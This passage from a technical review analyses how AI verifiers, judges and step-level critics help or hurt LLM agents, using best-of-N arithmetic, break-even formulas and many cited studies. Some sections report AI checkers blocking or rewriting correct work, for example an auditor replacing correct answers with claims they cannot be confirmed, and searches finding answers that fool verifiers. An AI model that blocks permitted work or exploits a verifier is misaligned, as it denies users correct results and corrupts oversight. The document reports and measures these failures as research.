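The patch judge from the first section gave its top rating of 95% to 40 of the 50 correct patches and 2 of the 50 wrong ones. If the agent solves the task 5% of the time and the system chooses at random among accepted patches, the judge's ceiling is 24%. If the system takes a top-rated patch instead, the ceiling is 51%, because a correct patch is 20 times as likely as a wrong one to get that rating.

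This estimate depends heavily on those two wrong patches. If the judge had given its top rating to only one wrong patch, and 70% to the other wrong patches it accepted, the ceiling would be 68%. If it had given its top rating to four, the ceiling would be 34%. Its accuracy would still be 90% in both cases. A test set of 100 patches provides very little information about the part of the score range that decides the result.

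Success can also fall as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that 1% of wrong patches score higher than any correct patch. This lowers the verifier's AUROC by at most 0.01, but the system submits one of these patches whenever a batch contains any. If the agent is right half the time, that happens in 5% of batches of ten attempts, 39% of batches of 100 and 99% of batches of 1,000.

Cobbe and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind in 2021. With their smaller verifier, the share of maths problems solved rose as the system chose among more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. Their explanation was that a wide enough search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. The decline had not yet begun at 100 solutions, the number they usually used.

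Later measurements show how much the accuracy of a verifier's top-scored answers can differ between subjects. Iyengar compared two ways to choose among answers from Llama-3.1-70B. One had language-model judges accept or reject each answer, and the other took the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On competition maths (MATH-500), Weaver's top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81% for the judges. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), it was right only about 43% of the time, and a single judge call did better, at 46% to 49%. A team that chose its method from the maths results would have chosen the worse one for science. On SWE-bench patches, taking the top score from 16 runs per issue beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points.

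Testing verifiers on pairs can also overstate how well they choose from a larger set. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of research agents, which search for information and write reports. Each pair contained a vetted run and a copy in which a language model had inserted one specific flaw, and two annotators checked the result. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the copy. Even the best judges passed on only about half the pairs, partly because ties counted as failures. Accuracy dropped when judges had to give the original the highest score in a set with four to seven flawed copies. It dropped more when the flaws were in the agent's steps than when they were in the final report.

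Part of that drop comes from having more candidates to choose from. A judge that guesses is right half the time on pairs and between an eighth and a fifth of the time on these larger sets. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, even a fairly good judge that is right on 78% of pairs will pick the one correct attempt out of five only about 52% of the time. A pairwise score therefore needs converting before anyone uses it to predict best-of-N results. The test by Wang and colleagues is also harder than most real selection problems in one respect, since the candidates are identical except for the inserted flaws.

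The other attempts can also be useful evidence. If ten solutions reach the same answer by similar routes, that answer is more likely to be right, but a verifier that processes each solution alone can't use this agreement. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier on the solving model's internal representations of all the answers to a maths problem at once. It raised best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. One baseline was a verifier of the same design that processed one solution at a time, so comparing the two isolates the value of including the others. A standard held-out test presents attempts one by one, so it can't measure how well a verifier uses the other attempts.

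Ji and colleagues showed their judge the competing rationales together, but not how often the agents had given each answer. With eight answers per question, the judge's top-ranked answer was right 69% of the time, compared with 64% for majority voting. A rule that combined the judge's ranking with the vote reached 71%. The judge's lead over voting shrank from 13.5 points with two answers per question to nothing with 14 to 16 answers. Votes are harder to count for patches, because two correct patches rarely have the same text.

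### Asking more judges

A majority vote among several unreliable judges works well when their mistakes are independent, but language models tend to accept the same wrong answers.

Iyengar gives an example in which adding judges makes accepted answers less likely to be correct. Say 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and a judge call accepts each of these 75% of the time but each of the other wrong answers only 5% of the time. One call then accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others. Suppose also that every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%, so a panel of any size accepts 90% of them. If the agent is right 40% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% with one call to 50% with the panel.

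Extra calls lower precision when they multiply the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. A rise in false positives alone isn't enough. If each call has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a single call accepts 60% of correct answers and a very large panel accepts them all. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel also accepts more wrong answers than a single call does.

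The condition held narrowly in real data. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on the Llama-3.1-70B answers and treated each call as a draw from the eight. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03.

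Precision fell on 61% of the maths problems, but average precision hardly changed, and final success changed by no more than 0.3 points either way. The extra calls were useless there but did little harm, apart from using money the system could have spent on more attempts. They did help on GPQA, where wrong answers passed less often, precision rose on 86% of the questions, and success rose by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

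The maths figures also illustrate how a held-out score can rise while the result in use gets worse. On a test set where three-quarters of the answers are correct, those rates would make the nine-call panel 1.1 points more accurate than a single call, but the share of its accepted answers that are correct would be 0.3 points lower.

Kwok and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked one verifier the same question repeatedly. Averaging the answers removes random variation between calls but not consistent bias. On pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. The later calls added little, which they attributed to shared biases on the harder examples. Accuracy was slightly higher when they split correctness into three criteria: meeting the specification, matching the expected output and being free of error signals in the logs. Each criterion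 alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

### What agents have gained

The same verifier produced some of the clearest results for agents. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each task in Terminal-Bench V2 five times and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, to choose among the attempts. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the chosen one 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so this one achieved about 38% of the possible gain. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and 3.4 points is about three of them.

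On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The patches had an average success rate of 76.1%, and the verifier's choices reached 78.2%. A perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%, so this one achieved a quarter of the possible gain. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so running three models and a verifier improved on it by 1.4 points.

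The gain was much larger when the agent had more room to improve. On Terminal-Bench, agents succeeded 52.6% of the time, and having the verifier choose among 20 attempts per task raised the success rate to 67.4%. The verifier compared every pair of attempts to get this result. A tournament with about half as many comparisons reached 66.3%.

On Terminal-Bench, the verifier was right on roughly 77% to 78% of pairs, yet it added 3.4 points in one experiment and 14.8 in another. The pairwise figure came from a separate sample of runs, so the verifier's accuracy may have differed slightly between the two experiments. But most of the difference in gains probably comes from the agents. An agent that already succeeds 83% of the time leaves few tasks with both successful and failed attempts to choose between.

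### Planning from a labelled pilot

All of this suggests measuring the agent and the verifier together. Iyengar did so with a pilot, usually 32 labeled attempts per task on half of a benchmark's tasks. From the pilot he estimated how *p*, *t* and *f* vary from task to task and how often different models fail on the same tasks. A planner then used the success formula to allocate a fixed budget. Depending on the experiment, it chose how many attempts to run, which models to use, how many judge calls to make or how strict a threshold to set. On the other half of the tasks, he compared its choices with the best choice in hindsight.

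In every setting, some version of the planner came within 0.8 points of that best choice, and in one it came within 0.02. Every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, always making nine judge calls lost 3.8 points on GPQA. Always using the strongest model lost 12 points on MATH, because small budgets weren't enough for even one attempt.

The SWE-bench experiment is the most relevant to held-out testing, since it compares different ways of describing the same verifier. The planner had to choose an acceptance threshold for each number of runs:

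| How the threshold was chosen | Points below the best choice |
|---|---|
| Planner, error rates that vary by issue | 0.33 |
| Planner, error rates pooled over issues | 2.36 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No verifier | 3.58 |

Planning with pooled error rates, the kind that a held-out test usually reports, was hardly better than using a default threshold. The verifier was more lenient on easy issues, which the pooled rates didn't show. The planner chose too strict a threshold with 16 runs to pick from. The better version needs several labelled runs of each issue, which most test sets don't have. A team also has to know which version to use. When Iyengar used the pilot to choose between the two, the loss was 0.56 points.

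The planner chose well among the options but predicted their success rates much less accurately. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, its largest prediction error at each budget averaged 11 points, but its choices lost only about half a point. Most of the error arose because the two halves of the benchmark differed in difficulty, which shifted every option's success rate by a similar amount and left the ranking of the options mostly intact.

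Its long-range forecasts had mixed results. Iyengar compared them with a simple power-law curve fitted to the pilot and extended to larger numbers of attempts. When a simulated verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers, the curve kept rising past the ceiling and missed by 7.6 points on average, while the formula missed by 1.9. On SWE-bench with fixed thresholds, the formula missed by 2.7 points and the curve by 6.7. With real unit tests, the formula's advantage shrank to about half a point. The curve was slightly better at predicting coverage alone, which doesn't depend on the verifier.

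Compared with the simple curve, the formula did worst at forecasting top-score selection on SWE-bench, where it missed by 3.3 points and the curve missed by 1.6. The forecast depended heavily on the assumed shape of the top of the score range. At 16 runs, it was 2.4 points too high when it used the shape from the pilot data and 7.4 points too low when it used a bell curve. He could not test beyond 16 runs with one agent, because no public data set he found had more than about 25 labelled runs per issue.

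A pilot's forecasts are also less accurate when the pilot differs from the agent in use. Iyengar used the oldest of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as a pilot to forecast coverage for the whole pool. With small pilots, every method he tested predicted far too little coverage, because the later systems were much stronger.

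## Why can an accurate verifier make a running agent worse?

A verifier that interrupts a running agent, unlike one that picks among finished attempts, can cause a run to fail when it would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues measured this with a step-level critic that had a held-out AUROC of 0.94. One of the three agents they connected it to lost about 26 percentage points on a question-answering benchmark.

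### One critic, three agents

The critic is a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on agent steps from two benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and GAIA contains general-assistant tasks that may require web browsing and other tools. On the 1,372 steps from the 21 test tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.982 for the agent built on Qwen-3-8B, 0.966 for GLM-4.7 and 0.897 for MiniMax-M2.1.

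Vasudev and colleagues then ran each agent with and without the critic on 100 HotPotQA tasks, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that the critic never saw in training. They tested both interventions, rollback (undoing the last action) and a warning, with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones. Here are the success rates in percent, averaged over two or three runs of every task:

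| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
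| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version of the critic raised any agent's average, and MiniMax lost between 25 and 35 points. The other two agents' losses on GAIA were all under 12 points, the smallest effect reliably detectable with 30 tasks. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, nine of the twelve averages rose. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen with uncalibrated warnings (p = 0.014, though this was the best of four settings). The paper's text also reports a 4.7-point gain from rollback on ALFWorld, but that figure matches a small pilot, and the gain in the full runs was 2.1 points.

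Many of MiniMax's lost runs never produced an answer. MiniMax left 3.3% of HotPotQA questions unanswered when it ran alone and 46.1% when it ran with the critic. An interruption made the agent change strategy, the new step triggered another interruption, and this continued until the run was out of steps. The same thing sometimes happened to Qwen. On a question about which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at the first step, but the critic interrupted, and Qwen searched until its budget ran out without submitting anything.

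### When rescues outweigh losses

In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen solved 58 tasks without the critic. With the critic, 7 of its 42 failures became successes and 11 of its 58 successes became failures, a net loss of four tasks.

In general, let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails by itself, *r* the recovery rate and *d* the disruption rate. The critic rescues a share *pr* of all tasks and ruins a share (1 − *p*)*d*, so

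change in success = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The two terms are equal when *p*(*r* + *d*) = *d*. The critic therefore helps only if the agent's failure rate is above the break-even value

*p*\* = *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In those 100 runs, *r* was 17% and *d* was 19%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the critic did more harm than good.

ALFWorld was the opposite case. In a pilot on 50 of its tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time. The critic turned 12% of the failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Qwen's failure rate was higher than that, and the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points. The critic can help despite spoiling more than half of the successful runs because only 11% of runs would have succeeded without it.

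In the full evaluation, rollback helped, as forecast, but by less than predicted. Qwen failed 94% of the time across all 202 tasks. At that failure rate, the formula with the pilot's values of *r* and *d* would predict a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points. The pilot's disruption rate was a very rough estimate because it was based on roughly five successes in each pass through the 50 tasks.

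A high failure rate alone doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen write patches for 30 software issues in a single step, without running any code. It failed on 90% of them, yet rollback lowered its success rate from 10.0% to 7.8%, and warnings left it unchanged. Retrying with no new information rescued almost no failed attempts, and as *r* approaches zero, the break-even failure rate approaches 100%.

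Some recoveries and disruptions would happen even without a critic, because an agent's runs vary. For Qwen on HotPotQA, taking the better of two runs without a critic would raise success from 57% to 68%. In 100 tasks, a second run would therefore turn 11 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. This gives an *r* of 26%, a *d* of 19% and a break-even of 43%, which equals the agent's failure rate. Using the same random seeds for both sets of runs may remove part of this variation. The net change is a fair measure with or without shared seeds, but a break-even value measured on one set of tasks may not apply to an easier or harder set.

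### Where the critic's accuracy comes in

The recovery and disruption rates each combine the critic's accuracy with the agent's response. Suppose the critic interrupts a share *h* of the runs that would fail and a share *a* of the runs that would succeed. Suppose also that an interruption rescues a share *u* of the failing runs it reaches and ruins a share *v* of the succeeding ones. Then *r* = *hu* and *d* = *av*, so

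change in success = *phu* − (1 − *p*)*av*.

A held-out test provides some information about *h* and *a* but none about *u* and *v*, which depend on the agent and on how the interruption affects it.

With uncalibrated probabilities, the critic interrupted GLM and MiniMax at similar rates, 2.5 and 2.8 times per task. Yet under rollback, GLM's HotPotQA score stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell from 64.0% to 38.0%. The critic was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax, but most of the difference probably comes from how the two agents react when a step is undone.

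Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much rollback would help if failure prediction were perfect, so that only runs that would otherwise fail were rolled back. On HotPotQA, success would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Perfect selection between two finished runs would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively.

Selection does better in this comparison because it uses a fresh attempt. A system that correctly predicted which runs would fail could abandon them, start again, and do as well as perfect selection. Rollback keeps the rest of the failing run, which may be why it rescues fewer tasks.

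Changing the threshold did not eliminate the loss. For Qwen on HotPotQA with calibrated rollback, thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 gave success rates of 43% to 54%, compared with 57% without the critic. Differences of a few points between thresholds mean little, since a threshold of 0.6 gave 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main results.

A more revealing test replaced the critic with simple rules:

| When the system interrupts Qwen on HotPotQA | Success |
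|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic does | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate is above 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate is above 0.7 | 54.0% |

At the same rate of interruption, the critic did only two points better than random timing. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from interrupting at all, and that better timing would not help much. Another possible explanation is that the critic could not tell failing runs from succeeding ones once it was in the loop. A critic that could should easily beat random timing, because it would leave most of the succeeding runs alone.

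### Was the critic accurate in use?

Qwen fails 43% of its HotPotQA runs, so the ceiling of 7.7 points implies that rollback rescues about 18% of them. If the critic interrupted 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the succeeding ones, a modest assumption for an AUROC of 0.98, it would rescue 0.43 × 0.90 × 0.18, or 7.0 points. Even if every interrupted success became a failure, the loss would be 0.57 × 0.10, or 5.7 points, leaving a net gain of 1.3 points. Rollback actually lowered Qwen's score by two to four points.

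The interruption counts explain why. In the 100 runs above, the system interrupted the agent at least three times on 78 tasks. Qwen had solved 58 of the 100 tasks without help, so at least 36 of those 78 were tasks it could solve alone. The critic therefore raised false alarms on at least 62% of the tasks Qwen had solved alone. A critic with an AUROC of 0.98 on those runs would not need to raise false alarms on so many of them.

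The held-out AUROC may have been too high. The 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, and all the steps in a run share a label, so there were far fewer than 1,372 independent cases. The AUROC also pools steps from different tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty.

Run length may matter too. Vasudev and colleagues found that every disruption they observed came from interrupting the agent in the first two steps of a run it would have completed correctly almost at once. If successful runs are short and failing runs are long, most late steps belong to failing runs. A critic could then score well by predicting failure at late steps, which wouldn't help at the first step. Computing AUROC only on first steps would test this.

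Forbidding interruptions in the first two steps recovered 2 to 3 points on HotPotQA, but a similar rule did not help on ALFWorld. When the system waited until after step 5 to interrupt, Qwen scored 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% without the critic.

The training labels also cause a problem because they came from the final results of runs. A sensible first step counted as a failing one if the agent made a mistake ten steps later. A critic trained this way predicts how a run will end if nobody intervenes, but deciding whether to interrupt requires knowing whether an interruption would improve the result.

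*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses labels closer to the decision of whether to intervene. GPT-5.5 reads a proposed action and the recorded continuation, then judges whether intervening at that point would improve the chance of finishing the task. If the agent is already correcting its own mistake, the label is to let it continue. These labels may still be wrong, because GPT-5.5 is estimating the outcome of a run that never took place.

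The best time to give an agent a critique can be hard to predict. In one comparison from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a critic gave an agent a single critique during each multi-step question. Moving the critique from step 3 to step 4 raised the success rate from 17.75% to 30.88%, with the same critic and agent. Any held-out score for the critic would be the same in both settings.

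Vasudev and colleagues used only one critic in the loop. Their results show that one held-out score can go with very different outcomes, but leave open whether a more accurate critic would have done less harm. They also trained larger critics with 14 billion parameters, but the best of these had a lower AUROC (0.927), and they did not use them to interrupt agents.

Some of the small effects may also be noise. In one check, the experimenters kept the warning intervention but removed its text, which should not affect the agent unless the silent version still used up steps. Qwen scored 52.0%, five points below its result with no critic. The separate recovery and disruption counts are even less reliable. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, the published counts for GLM are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, but the main results show no gain on either benchmark. MiniMax's collapse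 is far too large for any of these problems to explain.

### Checking work after the agent finishes

A verifier can instead wait until the agent stops. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares the two approaches using an agent's own stated confidence. One system made the agent reflect during the run when its confidence was low. The other let the agent finish and restarted the task if the final confidence was below a threshold. With a similar number of steps, waiting led to higher accuracy for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

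Waiting until the run ends also makes the verifier's job more like its held-out test, which uses finished runs. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured the same verifiers in both settings. Their verifiers, multimodal models that read an agent's screenshots and actions, tend to approve whatever the agent did, even when it failed. The researchers call this agreement bias. To reduce it, they first show the verifier only the task and the opening screenshot, and ask it to describe how such a task is normally done. The verifier then uses that description to judge the run.

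The experiments used verifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash for tasks in a web browser (VisualWebArena) and on a desktop computer (OSWorld). In the live tests, when the verifier rejected a browser agent, the agent received written feedback and continued. On the desktop, the verifier checked progress every five steps.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Correct runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Accuracy | Agent's success in the loop |
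|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | None | | | | 45% |
| VisualWebArena | Plain | 90% | 47% | 65% | 46% |
| VisualWebArena | Two-step | 84% | 71% | 76% | 54% |
| OSWorld | None | | | | 22% |
| OSWorld | Plain | 97% | 63% | 71% | 24% |
| OSWorld | Two-step | 92% | 81% | 83% | 27% |

The more accurate verifier helped more on both benchmarks, even though it accepted fewer of the correct runs. The held-out error rates also carried over well to live use. On old VisualWebArena runs, the two-step verifier rejected 16% of the correct ones. When running with the agent, it wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of all tasks, or 16% of the tasks the agent had solved.

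These mistakes did little damage. The 7.4% consists of 6.6% where the agent still succeeded and 0.8% where it failed. By comparison, 10% of tasks went from failure to success. In one case, the verifier twice rejected a correct answer, first because the agent had not searched for the product and then because it had not opened the product's page. The agent did both and gave the same answer a third time. In a more harmful case, the verifier required a price comparison that the task did not, and the agent ran out of steps trying to make it.

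Accuracy predicted the size of the gain less well. The plain verifier caught nearly half of the browser agent's failures but improved its success rate by only one percentage point. With the two-step verifier, the agent recovered from about a quarter of the failures caught. At that rate, the plain verifier would have improved the success rate by about six points. The two-step method changes the feedback as well as the verdict, so part of its advantage may come from better feedback.

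The same pattern appeared with Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a reflection on the verifier's assessment of its attempt and then starts the task again. With perfect verdicts, success on VisualWebArena rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With the plain verifier it soon levelled off, and with the two-step verifier it rose by up to 10.4 points. Andrade and colleagues also tried both verifiers on a robot simulation, where success was 24% without a verifier, 16% with the plain one and 32% with the two-step one. Each condition had only 50 attempts, so the apparent harm from the plain verifier amounts to four fewer successes.

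Checking finished work can still do more harm than good. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches for improvements to an agent's surrounding software. One candidate improvement was an auditor that compared every finished answer with the raw record and rewrote the answer where the two seemed to disagree. On 120 development questions about past agent runs, the auditor rewrote 82 answers. It repaired 5 and broke 9, and accuracy fell from 29.7% to 26.3%.

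This auditor corrected about 6% of the wrong answers and broke about 25% of the correct ones, so it would improve accuracy only if the model it audited failed on more than about 81% of the questions. That model, GPT-4o-mini, failed on 70%. A narrower auditor checked only questions about counts and states, and kept the draft answer unless the record contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, correcting 6 and breaking 4.

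On questions about long conversations, another auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer could not be confirmed. A complete system with two such auditors scored 82.2%, higher than the 80.3% scored by the version that the search kept. But those systems differed in other ways too, so the answer-by-answer comparison is the better test of the auditor.

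The checks that the search kept act earlier, before the agent commits to an intermediate result. One compares each note with its source as the agent saves it to memory, and it repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. When Parashar and colleagues switched off the checks in final tests on two benchmarks, scores fell from 70.8 to 64.1 on one, where the agent must discover hidden rules, and from 75.1% to 73.2% on the other. So early intervention is not always harmful. Unlike the critic's warnings on HotPotQA, these checks compare a specific claim with specific evidence.

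### A verifier that returns counterexamples

The clearest gains come when the verifier's feedback identifies the exact error. Sun and colleagues connected their agentic verifier to a working agent and used gpt-5.6-luna for both. The agent submits claims as it works, and the verifier checks them in the background and returns any refutation with a counterexample. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tries to stop before the verifier has certified its final claim is sent back to work, up to three times.

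| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed alone | Passed with verifier | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| CyberGym, a subset | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On Terminal-Bench, the verifier rescued 16 of the agent's 24 failures (67%) and disrupted 6 of its 63 successes (10%). The break-even failure rate is therefore about 12%, so this verifier could help an agent that was already doing well. The critic in the ALFWorld pilot could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time.

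On one FrontierMath problem, the plain agent and the agent with the verifier first reached the same wrong value. It differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical checks to detect. The verifier showed analytically that the value was wrong, and its agent corrected the answer.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If the verifier made no difference, gains and losses should be about equal, and a split as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time. The three benchmarks together had 30 gains and 9 losses, a split that would very rarely occur by chance.

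Extra computing is harder to rule out. Sun and colleagues did not test a plain agent that used as much computing as the far longer runs with the verifier. On CyberGym, where the agent has to find an input that crashes a vulnerable program, both versions had the same two-hour limit per task. The system also did not send the agent back to work when it stopped, so the gain there can't come from forced extra rounds. The plain agent may still have used much less of its time.

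The verifier had flaws that a held-out test could reveal. When Sun and colleagues used it to choose among recorded Terminal-Bench runs, it was credited with a correct choice on 30 of the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing runs. On two of the other six, it rejected the only passing run because it applied one clause of the task too literally. In the loop, such an error would send a finished agent back to change correct work, which could account for some of the six tasks lost in the loop.

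### Does the content of the feedback explain the difference?

Vasudev and colleagues warned the agent only that its action "may lead to task failure" and asked it to reconsider. An agent can't check such a warning, so it may abandon a correct answer. If the warning included a counterexample, the agent could test it against its own work and ignore the warning if the counterexample was wrong.

Vasudev and colleagues tried a longer message. It raised Qwen's HotPotQA score under calibrated warnings from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without a critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for this message contains only the predicted chance of failure and a request to try something else, although they describe it as an explanation fitted to the context. The experiment therefore did not test feedback that identifies an error.

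Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*. They changed one part of an agent system at a time over about 720,000 runs. One change returned error messages to the agent and allowed up to three retries. For Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, this fixed 76.9% of the failures that had left a visible error and 1.3% of the others. On a version of HotPotQA with the evidence supplied, the figures were 63.5% and 1.8%. Most of these fixes were simple, however. On SQuAD, 98.7% of the fixed failures began with an answer that broke the required format.

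Seeing an error is often not enough for an agent to correct its work. On a set of hard coding problems, the same agent saw an error in 70% to 76% of runs and repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results were too coarse to point to a fix. On spreadsheet tasks, it fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct spreadsheet. Jin and colleagues also tested a round of revision with no information about the result. It roughly doubled token use and raised the score by five points or more in only 7 of 96 comparisons.

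More specific feedback seems to help. *FLARE* (2026) reports that when a model repaired programs using the results of running them, also telling it which line was most likely to be wrong raised its success rate from 50.3% to 54.9% on one coding benchmark. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after every failure. The models tended to fix far more of the failed requirements when the critiques were written with access to the grading rubric. But a rubric reveals part of what the grader checks, and a verifier in ordinary use may not have one.

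The models in that study also differed in how well they used feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart when they made five independent attempts. The gap grew to 51.7 points when they received details of the failed tests between attempts. Some revisions fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke a requirement that had passed before. Yen and colleagues gave feedback only when an attempt had really failed, so their results measure recovery from real failures but not the damage false alarms do to correct work.

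*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares generic objections to an agent's actions with objections that name the suspected error. On familiar kinds of task, the agent's success rate was 16.4% without a critic, 20.3% with generic objections and 22.1% with specific ones. The difference between the two kinds of objection is within the margin of error. But the rate of false blocks, where the critic stops an action it should have allowed, fell from 9.4% with generic objections to 2.9% with specific ones. On unfamiliar tasks it fell only from 15.9% to 13.2%, which is also within the margin of error. This fits the idea that specific feedback protects correct work, at least on tasks like those the critic knows.

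The content of the feedback is therefore probably part of the explanation, but the two main studies differ in too many other ways to show how much it matters. Sun and colleagues used a much stronger agent than Qwen-3-8B, let it work far longer, and required conclusive evidence before the verifier could refute a claim. Running checks did not produce a clear gain in another study, where Parashar and colleagues had an auditor run difficult test cases against finished software. The auditor improved one task, but its effect across six tasks was within the noise, and token use was 3.2 times as high.

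Frequent feedback is not necessarily harmful. In *Opera* (2026), a critic reviews a coding agent's work and usually sends no notes. Of the models tested as critics, GPT-5.6 generally sent the most notes and also produced larger gains.

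## How do a verifier's mistakes build up over many steps?

A critic that judges every step of a run has many chances to make a mistake, so even a low error rate per step can affect most runs. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 5% of good steps. The chance that it flags nothing in a flawless 15-step run is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so it raises at least one false alarm in 54% of such runs. In flawless 70-step runs, it raises at least one false alarm 97% of the time. To limit false alarms to 5% of flawless 15-step runs, the critic could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of good steps.

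Missed errors add up in the same way. If a critic catches 80% of errors and a run contains ten, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Both calculations assume that the critic's mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make another more likely in the same run. But a critic that misreads an agent's coding style will probably do so repeatedly. In the extreme case, it flags every step in 5% of flawless runs and none in the others. Its error rate per step is still 5%, but only 5% of runs have a false alarm. In a milder case, it flags 2% of the steps in nine runs out of ten and 32% in the tenth, so about a third of runs have a false alarm.

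If the critic's misses are perfectly correlated, it catches all ten errors in 80% of runs and none in the other 20%. This is better than independent misses if a single missed error ruins the run. It is worse if one catch is enough to send the work back, because ten independent checks would almost never all fail. The error rate per step can be the same whether misses are correlated or independent, so the evaluator also has to count mistakes per run.

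One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two checks both flag a step. The second check has no effect if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If their mistakes are independent, false alarms fall to 0.25% of good steps and affect 3.7% of flawless 15-step runs. But the two checks together catch only 64% of errors, and the chance of catching all ten drops to about 1%.

### Compounding errors

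The arithmetic also assumes that the critic's decisions don't change the steps. If they do, one mistake can lead to others, as can happen in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer from recordings of good driving sees few examples of a car half off the road, so if a mistake puts the car there, the program may make many more. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the bound on the resulting total error grows with the square of the task's length.

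If the learner's error rate is *ε* in the states that the expert visits, and each of *T* steps has a loss between 0 and 1, then the learner's total loss is at most *T*²*ε* higher than the expert's. Roughly, the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, each with probability *ε*, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps.

Suppose a learner errs 1% of the time in familiar states and errs at every step after its first mistake. On average, it makes 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps, 2 in 20 steps and 37 in 100 steps. If it recovered immediately each time, it would make 0.1, 0.2 and 1 mistakes on average.

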